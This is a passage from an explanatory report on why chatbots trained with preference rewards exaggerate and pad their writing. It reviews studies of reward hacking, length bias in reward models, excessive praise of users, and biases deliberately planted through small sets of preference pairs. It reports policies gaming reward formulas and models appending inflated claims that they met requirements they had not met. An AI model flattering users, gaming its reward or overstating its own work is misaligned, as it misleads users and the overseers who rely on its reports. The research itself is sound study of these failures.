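They then multiplied the reward by a penalty that applies when the model's list is longer than the human annotators' list. They tried three versions of the penalty, 1/(n − m + 1), m/n and log m/log n, where n is the number of words in the model's list and m is the number in the annotators' list. If the model lists six words and the annotators listed two, the model keeps 20%, 33% or 39% of its reward, respectively.

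| Penalty | Score | Overlong lists | Reward degraded in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 68.39 | Yes | No |
| log m/log n | 68.05 | No | No |
| m/n | 67.79 | No | No |
| 1/(n − m + 1) | 67.60 | No | Yes |

All three penalties stopped the overlong lists and lowered the score by less than one point, so the extra words had contributed very little even to the flawed metric. Lian and colleagues recommend the two milder penalties.

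This experiment is direct evidence of reward hacking, with a known cause and a fix that worked, but it is weaker evidence about exaggeration. A list of near-synonyms for "angry" is closer to redundancy than to overstatement, and the reward came from a hand-written formula, not a model of human preferences. The experiment still shows that a policy will keep adding words when each one might raise the reward and none can lower it. Superlatives in a review could have the same effect on reward if labellers rarely object to them.

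### Overused words and emphatic corrections

Readers of chatbot prose often complain about emphatic self-correction, in which a writer rejects one description in favour of a grander one, as in "This is not a kettle. It is a new way to start your day." Classical rhetoric calls this device epanorthosis. It lends itself to exaggeration because the second description is usually stronger but rarely adds new evidence.

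Boggia (2026), in *Artificial Epanorthosis*, counted how often the device appeared per 10,000 words in human writing and in texts by three sizes of Anthropic's Claude model. In speeches, the models used it 33.5 times and the human speakers, who included Lincoln and Jefferson, used it 14.9 times. The smallest model used it about as often as the humans did, so the excess came from the two larger ones. In informal question-and-answer writing, the models used it less than people did (1.3 times against 8.2). Argument, journalism and encyclopedia articles showed no significant difference. The models used it 26.4 times in promotional text, but Boggia had no human advertising to compare with that.

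These results are tentative. The p-values were 0.03 for speeches and 0.05 for questions and answers, and Boggia notes that neither would remain significant after a strict correction for testing seven genres at once. The detector may also overcount the device in human writing. In a separate check on Italian text, 82% of its hits in model writing were real examples, compared with 17% in human writing. If the English version makes similar errors, many of the "corrections" it counted in human writing are ordinary uses of "not" and "but". In that case the models' excess in speeches is larger than it looks, and their deficit in informal answers may not exist.

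Boggia argues that a chatbot should aim for the human rate in each genre, not zero. That fits the advertisement case above, where the acceptable amount of emphasis depends on the text's purpose. The habit also seems easy to influence, since a one-line instruction in Italian reduced it by half to nearly three-quarters.

It is less clear why chatbots have the habit. Boggia mainly suspects promotional prose in the training data and labellers who prefer answers that sound confident, though he says the second is an inference. It rests partly on a study by Juzek and Ward of words that models overuse, such as "delve" and "intricate". By Boggia's account, they found no evidence that the architecture, the decoding method or the raw training data was responsible. Their comparisons were consistent with a role for preference training, but they left the question open. Applying their result to a whole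 rhetorical device, rather than single words, requires a further inference. Overused words are also not necessarily strong ones, since "delve into" means no more than "look into".

A stylistic habit in a finished chatbot doesn't reveal which stage of training produced it. For example, *Mysteries of mode collapse* originally attributed the repetitive habits of an OpenAI model called text-davinci-002 to reinforcement learning from human feedback. Its author later learned from several sources that OpenAI had not trained the model that way, and added a correction at the top.

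### Book reviews by chatbots and by readers

Comparing a chatbot with the pretrained model it came from gives a better clue to the cause. Boggia did not make this comparison, but Wu, Black and Chandrasekaran (2024) did for book reviews in *Generative Monoculture in Large Language Models*. They took 742 books from Goodreads, each with ten reader reviews, and asked several language models to write up to ten reviews of each book. A classifier then marked every review as positive or negative.

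Wu and colleagues report the share of books with an average score above 0.95. Since each review scores either 0 or 1 and no book has more than ten reviews, a book passes that threshold only if all its reviews are positive.

| Who wrote the reviews | Books with only positive reviews |
|---|---|
| Goodreads readers | 2.8% |
| Llama-2, pretrained only | 5.9% |
| Vicuna, after supervised fine-tuning | 44.7% |
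| Llama-2-chat, after preference training | 82.1% |
| GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 | 100% |

The pretrained model's reviews were almost as mixed as those of human readers, but the chatbots' reviews were not. This is good evidence that training after pretraining made the reviews more positive. It is less clear how much of the change came from preference training. Vicuna and Llama-2-chat started from the same pretrained model, but their developers fine-tuned them on different data, so the gap between 44.7% and 82.1% might partly reflect the data. All of these models date from 2023 or early 2024, and newer ones may behave differently.

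Requiring all ten reviews to be positive also makes the change look larger than it is for individual reviews. If every book were equally popular and 70% of reviews were positive, about 3% of books would have ten positive reviews. If 98% of reviews were positive, about 82% of books would. Real books differ in popularity, so this is only a rough guide, but it suggests that most reviews were already positive and the chatbot turned most of the remaining negative ones positive.

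Asking for variety helped only a little. When the prompt told Llama-2-chat to write as a particular named person, the share of books with only positive reviews fell from 82.1% to 58.1%, but for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 it stayed above 97%. Choosing words more randomly did not close the gap either, and at the highest setting much of the text was incoherent.

For exaggeration, the main limitation is that the classifier records the direction of an opinion but not its strength. "A decent read" and "the greatest novel ever written" both count as positive. The classifications are still somewhat relevant, because a set of reviews can exaggerate even if each one is mildly worded. The prompt supplied only a title, so a model's only evidence was what it had learned about the book in training. If the book divided its readers, that evidence supports a mixed verdict, and ten favourable reviews out of ten go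 beyond it.

### Measuring praise against what the user has earned

The benchmark by Vennemeyer and colleagues measures both how strong praise is and whether it is warranted, which the book-review study does not. It covers praise of the user, so it applies to exaggeration in product reviews only by analogy, but its method could be used for reviews too.

Each test case has a user with a stated or implied background, something the user says, and the chatbot's reply. A language model marks each sentence of the reply that praises the user and rates its intensity from 0 to 1. The observed praise is the total of these ratings. The warranted praise depends on the difference between the quality of the user's contribution and what one would expect from that person. For example, a correct sum warrants warm encouragement if the user is five years old, but so little praise if the user is an engineer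 that "Great work!" counts as excessive. The score is the observed praise minus the warranted praise, or zero if that is negative.

Adding up the ratings can give several mild compliments as much weight as one extravagant one. A long, repetitive reply may therefore score as excessive even if no single sentence in it is too strong. Anyone adapting the method to reviews would need to separate repetition from exaggeration, for example by also recording the strongest single claim.

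Measuring praise against its context seems to help identify when it is excessive. Vennemeyer and colleagues tested how often different measures rank a reply that people consider excessive above one that they don't. Their context-based score did so 91.9% of the time, compared with 70.0% for GPT-5.4 judging the replies without this framework and 76.3% for an earlier set of measures for flattery and validation.

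Two of the researchers made the human judgments. They used some of these to set the formula's parameters and tested the score on separate cases. As a check, they asked two experienced schoolteachers to label replies using only a definition of praise. On a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect, the teachers agreed with each other at 0.58 and with the researchers at 0.45 on average. People evidently share a rough idea of excessive praise but disagree about how much is too much, and the same is probably true of exaggerated reviews.

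By this measure, 12.0% of replies from Claude Sonnet 4.6 contained excessive praise, as did 15.1% from GPT-5.4, 29.0% from Qwen3 30B and 32.3% from DeepSeek V4 Flash. The rates varied widely by subject. Claude Sonnet 4.6 over-praised users in 0.3% of chemistry questions and 1.3% of economics questions, but in 41.9% of moral-reasoning tasks. On the moral tasks, GPT-5.4 reached 53.9% and DeepSeek V4 Flash 67.7%. One chatbot response attributed poetic depth to a randomly assembled sentence about the universe and "a jumble of balance".

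Chatbots rarely overstated when answers were simply right or wrong, but often did when quality was a matter of judgement. Product reviews, like moral questions, mostly depend on judgement, so chatbots might overstate in them too. The benchmark can't confirm that, and because it tests only finished chatbots, it also can't show whether preference training made overstatement more common.

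## Verbosity, or more words without more information

Unlike exaggeration, which depends on the writer's evidence, verbosity depends on what the reader needs. An experienced owner learns nothing from "Unplug the kettle before you descale it," but the warning could save a first-time owner from an electric shock. A chatbot often doesn't know which kind of reader it is answering, so it makes sense to include some extra explanation. Because readers' needs differ, nobody can tell from a word count alone whether a text is verbose.

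Suppose a chatbot adds one sentence to the plain kettle review. It might be any of these:

- "The handle does not get hot." This is redundancy, because the reader already knows that the handle stays cool.
- "Kettles play an important part in many kitchens." This is padding. It repeats nothing, but a buyer has no use for it.
- "This review weighs strengths against weaknesses to help you decide." This is needless self-explanation, which praises the review instead of describing the kettle.
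- "The lid was just as stiff after fifty uses." If the notes support it, this is useful detail.

All four make the review longer, so a reward model with a length bias overrates them. The first three are also much easier to write, since they need no further notes about the kettle. In their survey of reward hacking, Wang and colleagues give this as the general reason policies exploit surface features, which are easier to produce than better content.

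Self-explanation deserves its own category because it is addressed to whoever is grading the text. *Writing-Zero* (Jia, Yang and colleagues, 2025), an Alibaba study of creative writing, reports that chatbots trained against a learned score often append a long account of how well the response meets the user's requirements, even when it fails to meet them. The paper lists this separately from length bias. When the response falls short of the requirements, the added text is exaggerated as well as unnecessary.

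### Three simple measures

The most direct measure of verbosity is the number of distinct facts per 100 words. A second is the number of recurring phrases. A third is how much the text shrinks when compressed, since a compression program replaces repeated material with short instructions to copy it from earlier in the text. Readers can do a crude version by hand by replacing each run of two or more words that has already appeared with one copying instruction, counted as one word.

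Here are the results for the plain and padded kettle reviews from the first section:

| Measure | Plain review | Padded review |
|---|---|---|
| Words | 25 | 88 |
| Distinct facts per 100 words | 16 | 4.5 |
| Recurring phrases of three words or more | 0 | 1 |
| Words left after compression | 25 (100%) | 81 (92%) |

Only the first measure clearly detects the padding. The other two can't match phrases by meaning, and most of the padded review's redundancy is paraphrase, such as "stays cool" followed by "does not get hot". Its only recurring phrase is "a litre of water". The other two measures work much better on literal repetition. Review D, which is the same ten words written four times, shrinks from 40 words to 11.

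Counting facts also has a weakness, because trivia count as much as useful facts. Adding "The box is brown, the cable is black and the manual has twelve pages" to the plain review raises its density from 16 facts per 100 words to about 18, though most buyers don't care about these details. Someone also has to decide what counts as a distinct fact. A careless counter might give the padded review credit for two facts when it says that the handle is cool and that it is not hot.

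Length also affects compression. A long text usually compresses better than a short one, even if it is no more repetitive to read, because there is more earlier material to copy from. Comparisons are safest between texts of about the same length.

All these measures can also penalise repetition that helps the reader. Suppose a beginner's guide to descaling has these three instructions in separate steps:

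> Unplug the kettle before you add the descaler. Unplug the kettle before you rinse it. Unplug the kettle before you wipe the base.

The hand compression reduces these 23 words to 15, or 65% of their length, so by this measure the guide is far more repetitive than the padded review. But beginners often look up one step at a time, and anyone who reads only the last step needs the warning there. Training a chatbot to avoid repeated phrases could teach it to drop the second and third warnings.

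### How much of the reward came from length

Several research groups had noticed that language models wrote longer answers after reinforcement learning, but had mostly dismissed this as a side effect of PPO. In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) measured how much of the improvement in reward came from length.

Singhal and colleagues used three sets of preference pairs. WebGPT contains questions that call for long answers, and human labellers chose the preferred answer in each pair. Stack contains technical questions from StackExchange, and the preferred answer is the one with more upvotes. RLCD contains multi-turn conversations for which a language model wrote both answers, one of them under instructions such as "generate unhelpful outputs". The researchers trained a reward model on each set, then used PPO to train a policy against it. All the models were 7-billion-parameter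 versions of Llama.

| | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preference pairs | 19,600 | 100,000 | 40,000 |
| Correlation of reward with length | 0.72 | 0.55 | 0.67 |
| Mean length before PPO, in tokens | 100 | 203 | 59 |
| Mean length after PPO, in tokens | 230 | 257 | 94 |
| Rise in mean reward | 0.82 | 0.89 | 0.94 |
| Share of the rise found within length bands | 2.0% | 53.4% | 27.2% |

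The correlations come from sampling eight completions for each prompt and comparing their lengths with their scores. Comparing answers to the same prompt matters because some questions need longer answers than others.

For the last row, the researchers sorted completions into bands 20 tokens wide and compared the mean reward in each band before and after training. They then averaged these differences, giving more weight to bands with more completions. Suppose that short kettle reviews always score 0 and long ones always score 1, and that training raises the share of long reviews from 10% to 90%. The mean reward rises from 0.1 to 0.9 entirely because there are more long reviews. The gain within bands is zero, since short reviews still score 0 and long ones still score 1.

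WebGPT came close to this extreme, with 2% of the rise within the bands. That figure is less reliable than it looks, because training lengthened the answers so much that few bands contained answers from both before and after. Singhal and colleagues therefore repeated the training with a KL penalty three times as strong, which kept the average answer at 120 tokens. The share within bands was then 15.1% for WebGPT, 56.5% for Stack and 19.1% for RLCD, so most of the gain on two of the three tasks still came from longer answers. Stack may be the exception partly because its answers were already near the 256-token limit before training and had little room to grow.

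The remaining 85% or so for WebGPT is not all padding. Longer answers may also contain more information, and sorting by length can't separate the two. One of the paper's examples has both. On a multiple-choice question about which mixture a strong magnet will separate, the model before PPO picks paper cups and plastic cups. After PPO it correctly picks iron nails and aluminium nails, but it then adds seven more sentences, most of them unnecessary, including remarks on the colour of glass and the crystal structure of salt and sand.

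#### Rewarding length alone

Singhal and colleagues then discarded the learned reward model and trained policies on this formula instead:

R(y) = 1 − |len(y)/L − 1|

Here len(y) is the length of the completion y, and L is a target length, which is 156 tokens for WebGPT, 250 for Stack and 120 for RLCD. A completion scores 1 if it has exactly the target length and less if it is shorter or longer, regardless of its content. For WebGPT, an answer of 100 tokens scores 0.64 and one of 230 tokens scores 0.53.

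They compared the results with the supervised model on 500 prompts per task. A panel of simulated annotators built on OpenAI models judged the comparisons. The table shows how often the panel preferred each system to the supervised model, with the mean length in tokens in brackets.

| System | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO with the learned reward | 58% (230) | 58% (257) | 63% (94) |
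| PPO with the length formula | 56% (118) | 59% (252) | 64% (98) |
| PPO with the length formula, no KL penalty | 53% (167) | 58% (248) | 51% (163) |
| Longest of eight supervised answers | 48% (141) | 57% (249) | 52% (117) |

By this evaluation, the length formula did about as well as a reward model trained on tens of thousands of human or automatic preferences.

The judges' preference for long answers may be part of the explanation, but the last row is evidence against it being the full explanation. On WebGPT, picking the longest of eight answers gave a mean length of 141 tokens and a win rate of 48%, while the length formula gave shorter answers and a win rate of 56%. Singhal and colleagues suggest that the KL penalty matters here. The supervised model would rarely write a highly repetitive answer, so the penalty discourages reaching the target length through repetition and may push the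 policy towards more descriptive answers. The win rates on WebGPT and RLCD fall without the penalty, but the researchers did not test this explanation directly.

So training on length alone may have improved some answers. The study had no human readers and didn't count facts or repetitions, so it's unclear how much of the added text was useful. It does show that these learned rewards depended heavily on length, and that a popular evaluation method could barely distinguish them from a formula that measures only length.

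#### Inside the reward models

The preference data favoured long answers only slightly. A rule that always picks the longer answer matches the recorded preference in 55.7% of WebGPT pairs, 59.6% of Stack pairs and 63.1% of RLCD pairs. The reward models were more accurate, at 61.5%, 70% and 80% respectively, but their scores still correlated strongly with length.

Singhal and colleagues looked for the reason by tracking each reward model's confidence in every training pair over several passes through the data. For most pairs, confidence stayed near zero, meaning that the model never learned to separate the two answers. When the model was strongly confident, it mostly favoured the longer answer, even in pairs it got wrong. They conclude that a small number of "easy" pairs, in which the longer answer wins, may have a disproportionate influence on training. A larger reward model, with 13 billion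 parameters, was only marginally more accurate.

These experiments used small models that are now more than three years old, and their 256-token cap is very low by current standards. The reward models that companies use today may be better. Two later studies give some idea of whether the problem has persisted.

### Length in newer models

Jia and colleagues trained a 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, mainly on Chinese writing tasks. In one run they used a conventional reward model, which gives each response a single number. In another, called Writing-Zero, the reward model was a language model that compares two responses and writes a critique before scoring them. The researchers also had a model that had gone through supervised fine-tuning only. They measured the mean length of each model's responses and of the unneeded explanations attached to them:

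| Model | Response | Explanation | Explanation as a share of response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on single scores | 1,872 | 417 | 22% |
| Writing-Zero | 1,292 | 58 | 4% |
| Supervised model | 1,251 | 125 | 10% |

The model trained on single scores wrote responses 50% longer than the supervised model's. If the response lengths include the explanations, self-explanation accounts for 292 of the extra 621 units, or 47%. The paper gives no unit, and character and token counts can differ a good deal in Chinese text, so the percentages are safer to compare than the raw figures.

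Both reinforcement-learning runs started from the pretrained model, for which Jia and colleagues give no response length, so the last row is not a measurement from before training. The two runs also used different training algorithms, so the gap between 1,872 and 1,292 may not be due to the reward model alone. Some responses from the single-score run degenerated into unreadable text early in training, which could also have affected its average.

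In one of the paper's sample responses, a user asks for a few words for a card to say goodbye to a cat after fifteen years together. A model trained on single scores, this time starting from the supervised model, offers four versions, followed by notes on their design, such as that mentioning fifteen years stresses the long companionship. The counterpart trained with the comparing reward model writes only one version but adds five design notes. The alternative versions might be useful to someone choosing what to write, but the notes seem unnecessary.

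Human judges saw less difference between these two models than the sample might suggest. In 166 test cases, they preferred the model trained with the comparing reward model 28 times and the other model 18 times, and rated the other 120 pairs as equal. Jia and colleagues do not report output lengths for these two models. On their own set of creative writing, the single-score reward model predicted preferences better, at 64.7% against 57.5%, although it had also learned from much more data. Its higher accuracy on a fixed set of texts evidently did not make it a safer target for training.

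#### GPT-5 as the judge

*RLAR* (Feng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compares several kinds of reward while keeping the training algorithm the same. The researchers trained two 8-billion-parameter models on a mixture of maths, code, translation and chat. One reward was a score from GPT-5, which they prompted to grade each answer. Another came from their own system, also called RLAR, in which a language model finds or writes a suitable reward for each prompt, such as a program that checks the answer to a maths problem. For a third, they chose rewards for each task by hand. None of the runs penalised length.

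| Reward | Llama-3.1-8B, mean length | Qwen3-8B, mean length |
|---|---|---|
| Before this training | 153 | 1,064 |
| GPT-5 as judge | 203 | 1,462 |
| RLAR | 142 | 986 |
| Hand-chosen rewards | 77 | 693 |

Feng and colleagues state that training on GPT-5's scores gave outputs 30% longer than training on RLAR or the hand-chosen rewards. In their own measurements, though, outputs from the GPT-5 runs were 43% and 48% longer than those from the RLAR runs, and more than twice as long as those from the runs with hand-chosen rewards. The 30% figure is closer to the increase over the starting models, which was 33% for Llama and 37% for Qwen. This paper gives no unit of length either, but the ratios don't depend on it.

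Feng and colleagues also trained both models against four smaller reward models, and the average output became shorter in six of the eight runs. Shorter outputs were not necessarily better. In one of these runs, Llama's average output length fell to 90 and its score on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, fell from 60.5% to 1.2%.

Longer answers sometimes came with higher scores. With GPT-5 as the judge, Qwen's score on the same problems rose from 32% to 92%. But the hand-chosen rewards raised it to 95% with outputs less than half as long on average, so most of the extra length was probably unnecessary for those problems. The length figures are averages over all the tasks, so they don't show where the extra text appeared and provide little information about product reviews in particular.

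### Would a length-neutral reward model stop the growth?

Chatbots can also write longer answers for reasons other than bias in the reward model. To identify these cases, developers can ask whether answers would still get longer if the same training run used a length-neutral reward model, meaning one that gives equal scores to a short text and a long one with equally good content. They can check for neutrality with controlled pairs, which the section "Testing a reward model for these biases" describes.

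If the reward model's bias toward length makes answers grow, a reward model that is neutral about length should stop the growth, except for additions that readers find useful. Singhal and colleagues came close to running this test. They removed preference pairs until longer answers won as often as shorter ones at every size of length gap. On Stack, this lowered the correlation between reward and length from 0.55 to −0.09. A policy trained on the new reward wrote 148 tokens on average, compared with 257 for the original policy and 203 for the supervised model. Simulated judges preferred its answers to the original policy's 57% of the time.

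Balancing the pairs worked less well on the other two tasks. On RLCD the correlation fell only from 0.67 to 0.62, so the reward was still not neutral, and the policy's outputs still grew from 59 tokens to 82. On WebGPT the correlation disappeared, but the reward model's accuracy at predicting preferences fell to 52.6%, barely above chance. The paper reports no trained policy for that case.

Lowering the correlation does not necessarily shorten the output. In a second method, the researchers added training pairs in which a real answer to the prompt is ranked above an answer to a different prompt. This lowered the correlation on RLCD from 0.67 to 0.43 without reducing accuracy, but the trained policy's output grew from 94 tokens to 112.

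PPO does not seem to lengthen answers by itself. Singhal and colleagues also trained a reward model to prefer harmless answers. A short refusal is often the most harmless answer, and the model's scores had a correlation with length of about −0.3. PPO against this reward did not make the outputs longer, as one would expect if the rewards caused the growth on the other tasks. When the team instead kept the original helpfulness rewards and changed the PPO stage, for example by strengthening the KL penalty or discarding long outputs, every run that trained successfully still ended with longer answers than the supervised model.

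#### Direct preference optimisation

DPO has no separate reward model to neutralise, but it can still lengthen answers. In Singhal and colleagues' experiments, it raised the average answer length from 100 tokens to 164 on WebGPT, from 203 to 248 on Stack and from 59 to 68 on RLCD. One likely cause is preference pairs that favour long answers. Training on pairs with balanced lengths is the equivalent of the neutrality test.

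DPO's formula may also contribute to longer outputs. Its implicit score is β times the logarithm of π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x), which is a sum with one term per token. If training raises every term by 0.01, the sum rises by 0.5 for a 50-token answer and by 2 for a 200-token answer. So when the preferred answer is longer, a slight increase in the probability of every token can be enough to separate the pair's scores. If outputs kept growing after a developer had balanced the pairs by length, the algorithm would be the most likely cause. Singhal and colleagues did not try this with DPO, so we can't tell from their figures how much each cause contributes.

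#### Wrong answers under GRPO

Many recent systems, including those of Feng and colleagues, use group relative policy optimisation (GRPO). For each prompt, the policy writes a group of answers. GRPO takes each answer's reward, subtracts the group's mean reward and divides by the group's standard deviation. The result, called the advantage, is positive for answers that score above the group's average and negative for those below it. Every token in an answer gets the same advantage, which GRPO then divides by the number of tokens in that answer.

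The last division affects right and wrong answers differently. Suppose two wrong answers, one of 200 tokens and one of 400, both have an advantage of −1. Training lowers the probability of each token with a weight of 0.005 in the short answer and 0.0025 in the long one. It therefore discourages each token of a short wrong answer more strongly, and the wrong answers that remain tend to be long. Among right answers, the division favours short ones.

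A length-neutral reward model would not change this, because the effect is the same even when a simple program checks the answers. *R²PO* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) used such a program to train a 3-billion-parameter model on school maths problems. From an early stage of GRPO training to a late one, the average wrong answer grew from 281 to 295 tokens, while the average right answer stayed at 212.

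That is a small change, and the evidence for its cause is weak. The measurement covered 100 problems, and the late model probably got only about 20 of them wrong. Its remaining mistakes may also have been on harder problems, which tend to need longer answers. In the GR3 study, discussed in the section on corrections, output length doubled under GRPO.

A better test would keep the reward the same and change only the division. For instance, the DAPO variant divides by the total number of tokens in the group, so that every token counts equally. If wrong answers then stopped getting longer, the original division was probably the cause.

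Both causes can operate in the same run. Jia and colleagues used GRPO to train their single-score model, which produced the long responses. Creative writing has no wrong answers in the mathematical sense, but about half the responses in a typical group score below average, and GRPO treats those the way it treats wrong answers. Finding out how much of the 1,872 came from the reward model would require repeating the run twice, once with a length-neutral score and once with the original score and a different division.

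#### Reasoning that needs the space

Some models write out their reasoning before they answer, and on difficult problems the extra steps can make the answer more accurate. A length-neutral reward model would largely preserve this growth in length, since longer reasoning would still earn more reward by producing better answers. Developers can test whether the extra steps help by shortening the reasoning and seeing whether accuracy falls. Feng and colleagues did not penalise length in training because they had found no consistent relation between length and performance.

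Few product reviews should need much reasoning. When a model does reason first, a developer measuring its verbosity should count the reasoning separately from the review, because the buyer reads only the review. Using two thousand tokens to check the notes may cost money and delay the review by a few seconds, but it does not make a 25-word review verbose.

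## Where reward models learn to prefer enthusiasm and length

A reward model learns any preference for superlatives or long answers from preference pairs. The bias can begin with labellers' tastes, the answers they had to choose between, or how the model generalises from their choices. The evidence on length is fairly consistent at each stage, but the evidence on enthusiasm is thinner, and some of it suggests the opposite bias.

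### What people choose

*Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023) studied what labellers like by comparing the answers they chose with those they rejected in 15,000 pairs from a public helpfulness dataset. GPT-4 labelled the answers for 24 features, and a regression estimated how well each feature predicted the choice. Agreement with the user's beliefs was among the best predictors.

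The way researchers ask for preferences also matters. In *Peering Through Preferences* (2023), some annotators compared two answers side by side while others rated each answer separately, and the two methods sometimes gave conflicting results. In one example, the annotators who compared answers chose the denser one and found the other dull. A plain kettle review might also seem dull beside one about "the best kettle ever made".

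Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2025), in *From Lists to Emojis*, counted features in four preference datasets, two of which appear in the table. One contains votes by users of Chatbot Arena, a public website for comparing chatbots, and the other contains GPT-4's verdicts in AlpacaEval, an automatic benchmark.

| | Arena users, chosen | Arena users, rejected | GPT-4, chosen | GPT-4, rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
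| Mean length in words | 192 | 160 | 325 | 239 |
| Contains a list | 38.8% | 31.7% | 61.7% | 50.0% |
| Contains bold text | 7.6% | 4.5% | 42.8% | 16.8% |
| Contains an exclamation mark | 18.5% | 15.8% | 23.3% | 21.8% |

Chosen answers were longer than rejected ones in all four datasets. Exclamation marks, the closest measure of enthusiasm in these counts, were more common in chosen answers in two datasets and slightly more common in rejected answers in the other two. Even the difference in length can be very small. In the data examined in *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026), chosen answers averaged 956 characters and rejected ones 940.

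### How a mild tilt becomes a rule

Suppose a reward model learns from 100 pairs of kettle reviews, and labellers chose the longer review in 60 of them, which is close to the rates in the three datasets that Singhal and colleagues used.

In 40 of the pairs, one review is clearly better, perhaps because the other gives the wrong boiling time, and the reward model can tell which. Labellers chose the better review every time, and it happened to be the longer one in 20 pairs. In the remaining 60 pairs, the reward model can't tell which review has the better content. Labellers chose the longer review in 40 of these and the shorter one in 20. Here is how well three simple rules predict the labellers' choices:

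| Rule | Correct predictions out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Always pick the longer review | 60 |
| Pick the better review if the content is clear, otherwise toss a coin | 70 |
| Pick the better review if the content is clear, otherwise pick the longer one | 80 |

Training pushes the reward model towards the third rule because that rule predicts the most choices. By the Bradley–Terry formula, the best-fitting bonus for the longer review in the unclear pairs is ln(40/20), or about 0.69. The reward model then gives this bonus to the longer review in every pair it can't rank by content, including the 20 where labellers chose the shorter one. If a developer trains a policy against this score with β = 0.1, the bonus multiplies the optimal policy's odds of writing the longer review rather than the shorter one by exp(0.69/0.1), or about 1,000.

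The labellers need not have made any mistakes. In the 40 unclear pairs where they chose the longer review, they may have chosen it for a useful detail that the reward model did not detect, so the model learned to reward length instead.

The same thing seems to happen with real data. Other researchers had trained a reward model called FsfairX on one of Zhang and colleagues' datasets, which has 700,000 pairs. For each feature, Zhang and colleagues tested that model on 200 pairs of answers that differed only in whether they had the feature. The first column below, calculated from their counts, is the share of answers with each feature that were chosen in the training pairs.

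| Feature | Share on the chosen side in training | How often FsfairX preferred the version with the feature |
|---|---|---|
| Bold text | 58% | 95.5% |
| List | 58% | 68.5% |
| Link | 53% | 64.5% |
| Affirmative phrasing | 52% | 59.5% |
| Exclamation mark | 49% | 28.5% |
| Emoji | 45% | 15% |

FsfairX leaned the same way as its training data on all six features, but much further. The training column somewhat understates the lean in the data because it includes pairs where both answers have the feature, which move the percentage towards 50%. The test column also measures how often the feature wins, not how much it adds to the score. If two answers differ only in their bold text, even a tiny bonus for bold decides the result.

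The last two rows show that not every reward model favors enthusiasm. This one scored answers higher when they had no exclamation marks or emojis. To find out whether a particular reward model favors enthusiasm, a developer has to test it or examine its training data, as *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) also did.

Preference data can also predict what a chatbot will learn. In *Anatomy of Post-Training*, Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026) broke a language model's internal activity into features, many of which correspond to recognisable concepts or styles. They grouped related features and measured which groups were more active on chosen answers than on rejected ones. They then trained Llama-3.1-8B on the same preference pairs with DPO and measured how its answers changed. The differences between chosen and rejected answers predicted these changes with an R² of 0.9, where 1 would be a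 perfect fit. Predictions for particular kinds of prompt were less accurate, with an R² of 0.58.

### Planting a bias on purpose

These comparisons don't prove that the tilt in the data causes the bias, so Zhang and colleagues created a tilt themselves. They removed every pair containing a list from a preference dataset, then added a small number of new pairs in which the preferred answer had a list and the rejected answer was the same text without it. They did the same for bold text, and trained a reward model on each mixture.

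| Biased pairs added | Preference for bold text | Preference for lists |
|---|---|---|
| None | 57.5% | 51.0% |
| 0.14% | 61.0% | 71.5% |
| 0.35% | 66.0% | 74.0% |
| 0.70% | 88.0% | 77.5% |

The 0.70% addition was only a few hundred pairs. So few can have a large effect because the researchers had removed all the other lists, which made the new pairs the reward model's only direct evidence about lists. The same pairs would probably matter less in an ordinary dataset, where labellers sometimes reject answers with lists.

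Zhang and colleagues then trained chatbots against the biased reward models, and the chatbots used bold text and lists more often. The increase was largest with PPO and with a version of DPO that repeatedly collects and scores new answers from the model being trained. One round of this version, with 20,000 prompts, produced about as much bias as ordinary DPO did with 60,000. In another run, both features became more common even with the reward model trained without any biased pairs, so removing a feature from the data did not make the reward neutral.

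Bhalla and colleagues ran the closest equivalent experiment for enthusiasm. They planted several traits, one at a time, including cheerfulness, overconfidence and a habit of bringing up goblins. For 5% of the prompts in the preference data, they wrote new pairs in which the chosen answer had the trait and the rejected one was neutral. The trained model picked up each trait, but the preference pairs were not solely responsible, because the team had also rewritten 5% of the supervised fine-tuning examples.

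### What Arena's voters prefer

Chatbot Arena, now called Arena, lets anyone type a prompt and compare answers from two anonymous chatbots. The user votes for one answer, calls it a tie or rejects both, and then learns which chatbots wrote them. The site uses the votes to rank chatbots, and developers often cite these rankings when they release a new model. It has also published large sets of votes, which researchers use as preference data.

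Because a chatbot can win votes through style as well as substance, Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang, in *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*, tried to separate the two. They started with the Bradley–Terry formula, which gives each chatbot a strength s, and added a term for style:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(s_A − s_B + g·z)))

Here z is the difference in style between the two answers and g is the weight that voters give it. For length, z is the difference in tokens divided by the total for both answers, so it is 0.02 for answers of 520 and 500 tokens but 0.33 for answers of 40 and 20. The full regression has similar terms for headings, bold text and lists. Fitting all the terms together gives each chatbot a strength that excludes the votes its style would be expected to win.

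Length had by far the largest effect of the four. After the adjustment, GPT-4o-mini and Grok-2-mini fell below most leading models of the time, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama-3.1-405B rose substantially.

Arena later extended the method to tone by counting emojis and rating the tone of each chatbot's side of the conversation from "very negative" to "very positive". Gemini 2.0 Flash assigned the ratings, with instructions to ignore the subject matter. Very positive answers beat neutral ones 64% of the time and negative ones 78% of the time. A positive tone still had a strong effect when the analysts left formatting out of the regression.

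Neutral answers lost to every other tone except negative, and even very negative answers beat them 54% of the time. Arena attributes this to some users asking to be insulted, with prompts like "Roast me", and voting for the chatbot that does it well. A simple reward for cheerfulness would favor the wrong answers to those prompts.

Both analyses are observational. Li and colleagues note that longer answers may also be better, for example when a chatbot explains its reasoning, and Arena gives a similar warning about tone. The 64% figure is especially hard to interpret because it is a raw win rate. If the best chatbots are also the most cheerful, they will win many votes for reasons unrelated to tone.

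#### The Llama 4 episode

When Arena controlled for style and tone, Grok-3 and Llama-4-Maverick-Experimental were among the models that dropped, while Claude 3.7 rose. The Llama model was already controversial. When Meta released Llama 4 Maverick in April 2025, it advertised a high Arena score that belonged to an experimental version tuned for conversation, not to the version people could download. Arena ranked the downloadable version far lower.

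*Estimating Consumer Preferences for LLMs* (Caoui, 2025), an economist's analysis of Arena data, gives some idea of how the two versions differed. After controlling for topic and date, the experimental model's answers were the longest and most often positive among the nine Meta models. But it had higher estimated appeal than the released version even after controlling for style, so style may not explain the whole gap.

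#### How much tone and length are worth

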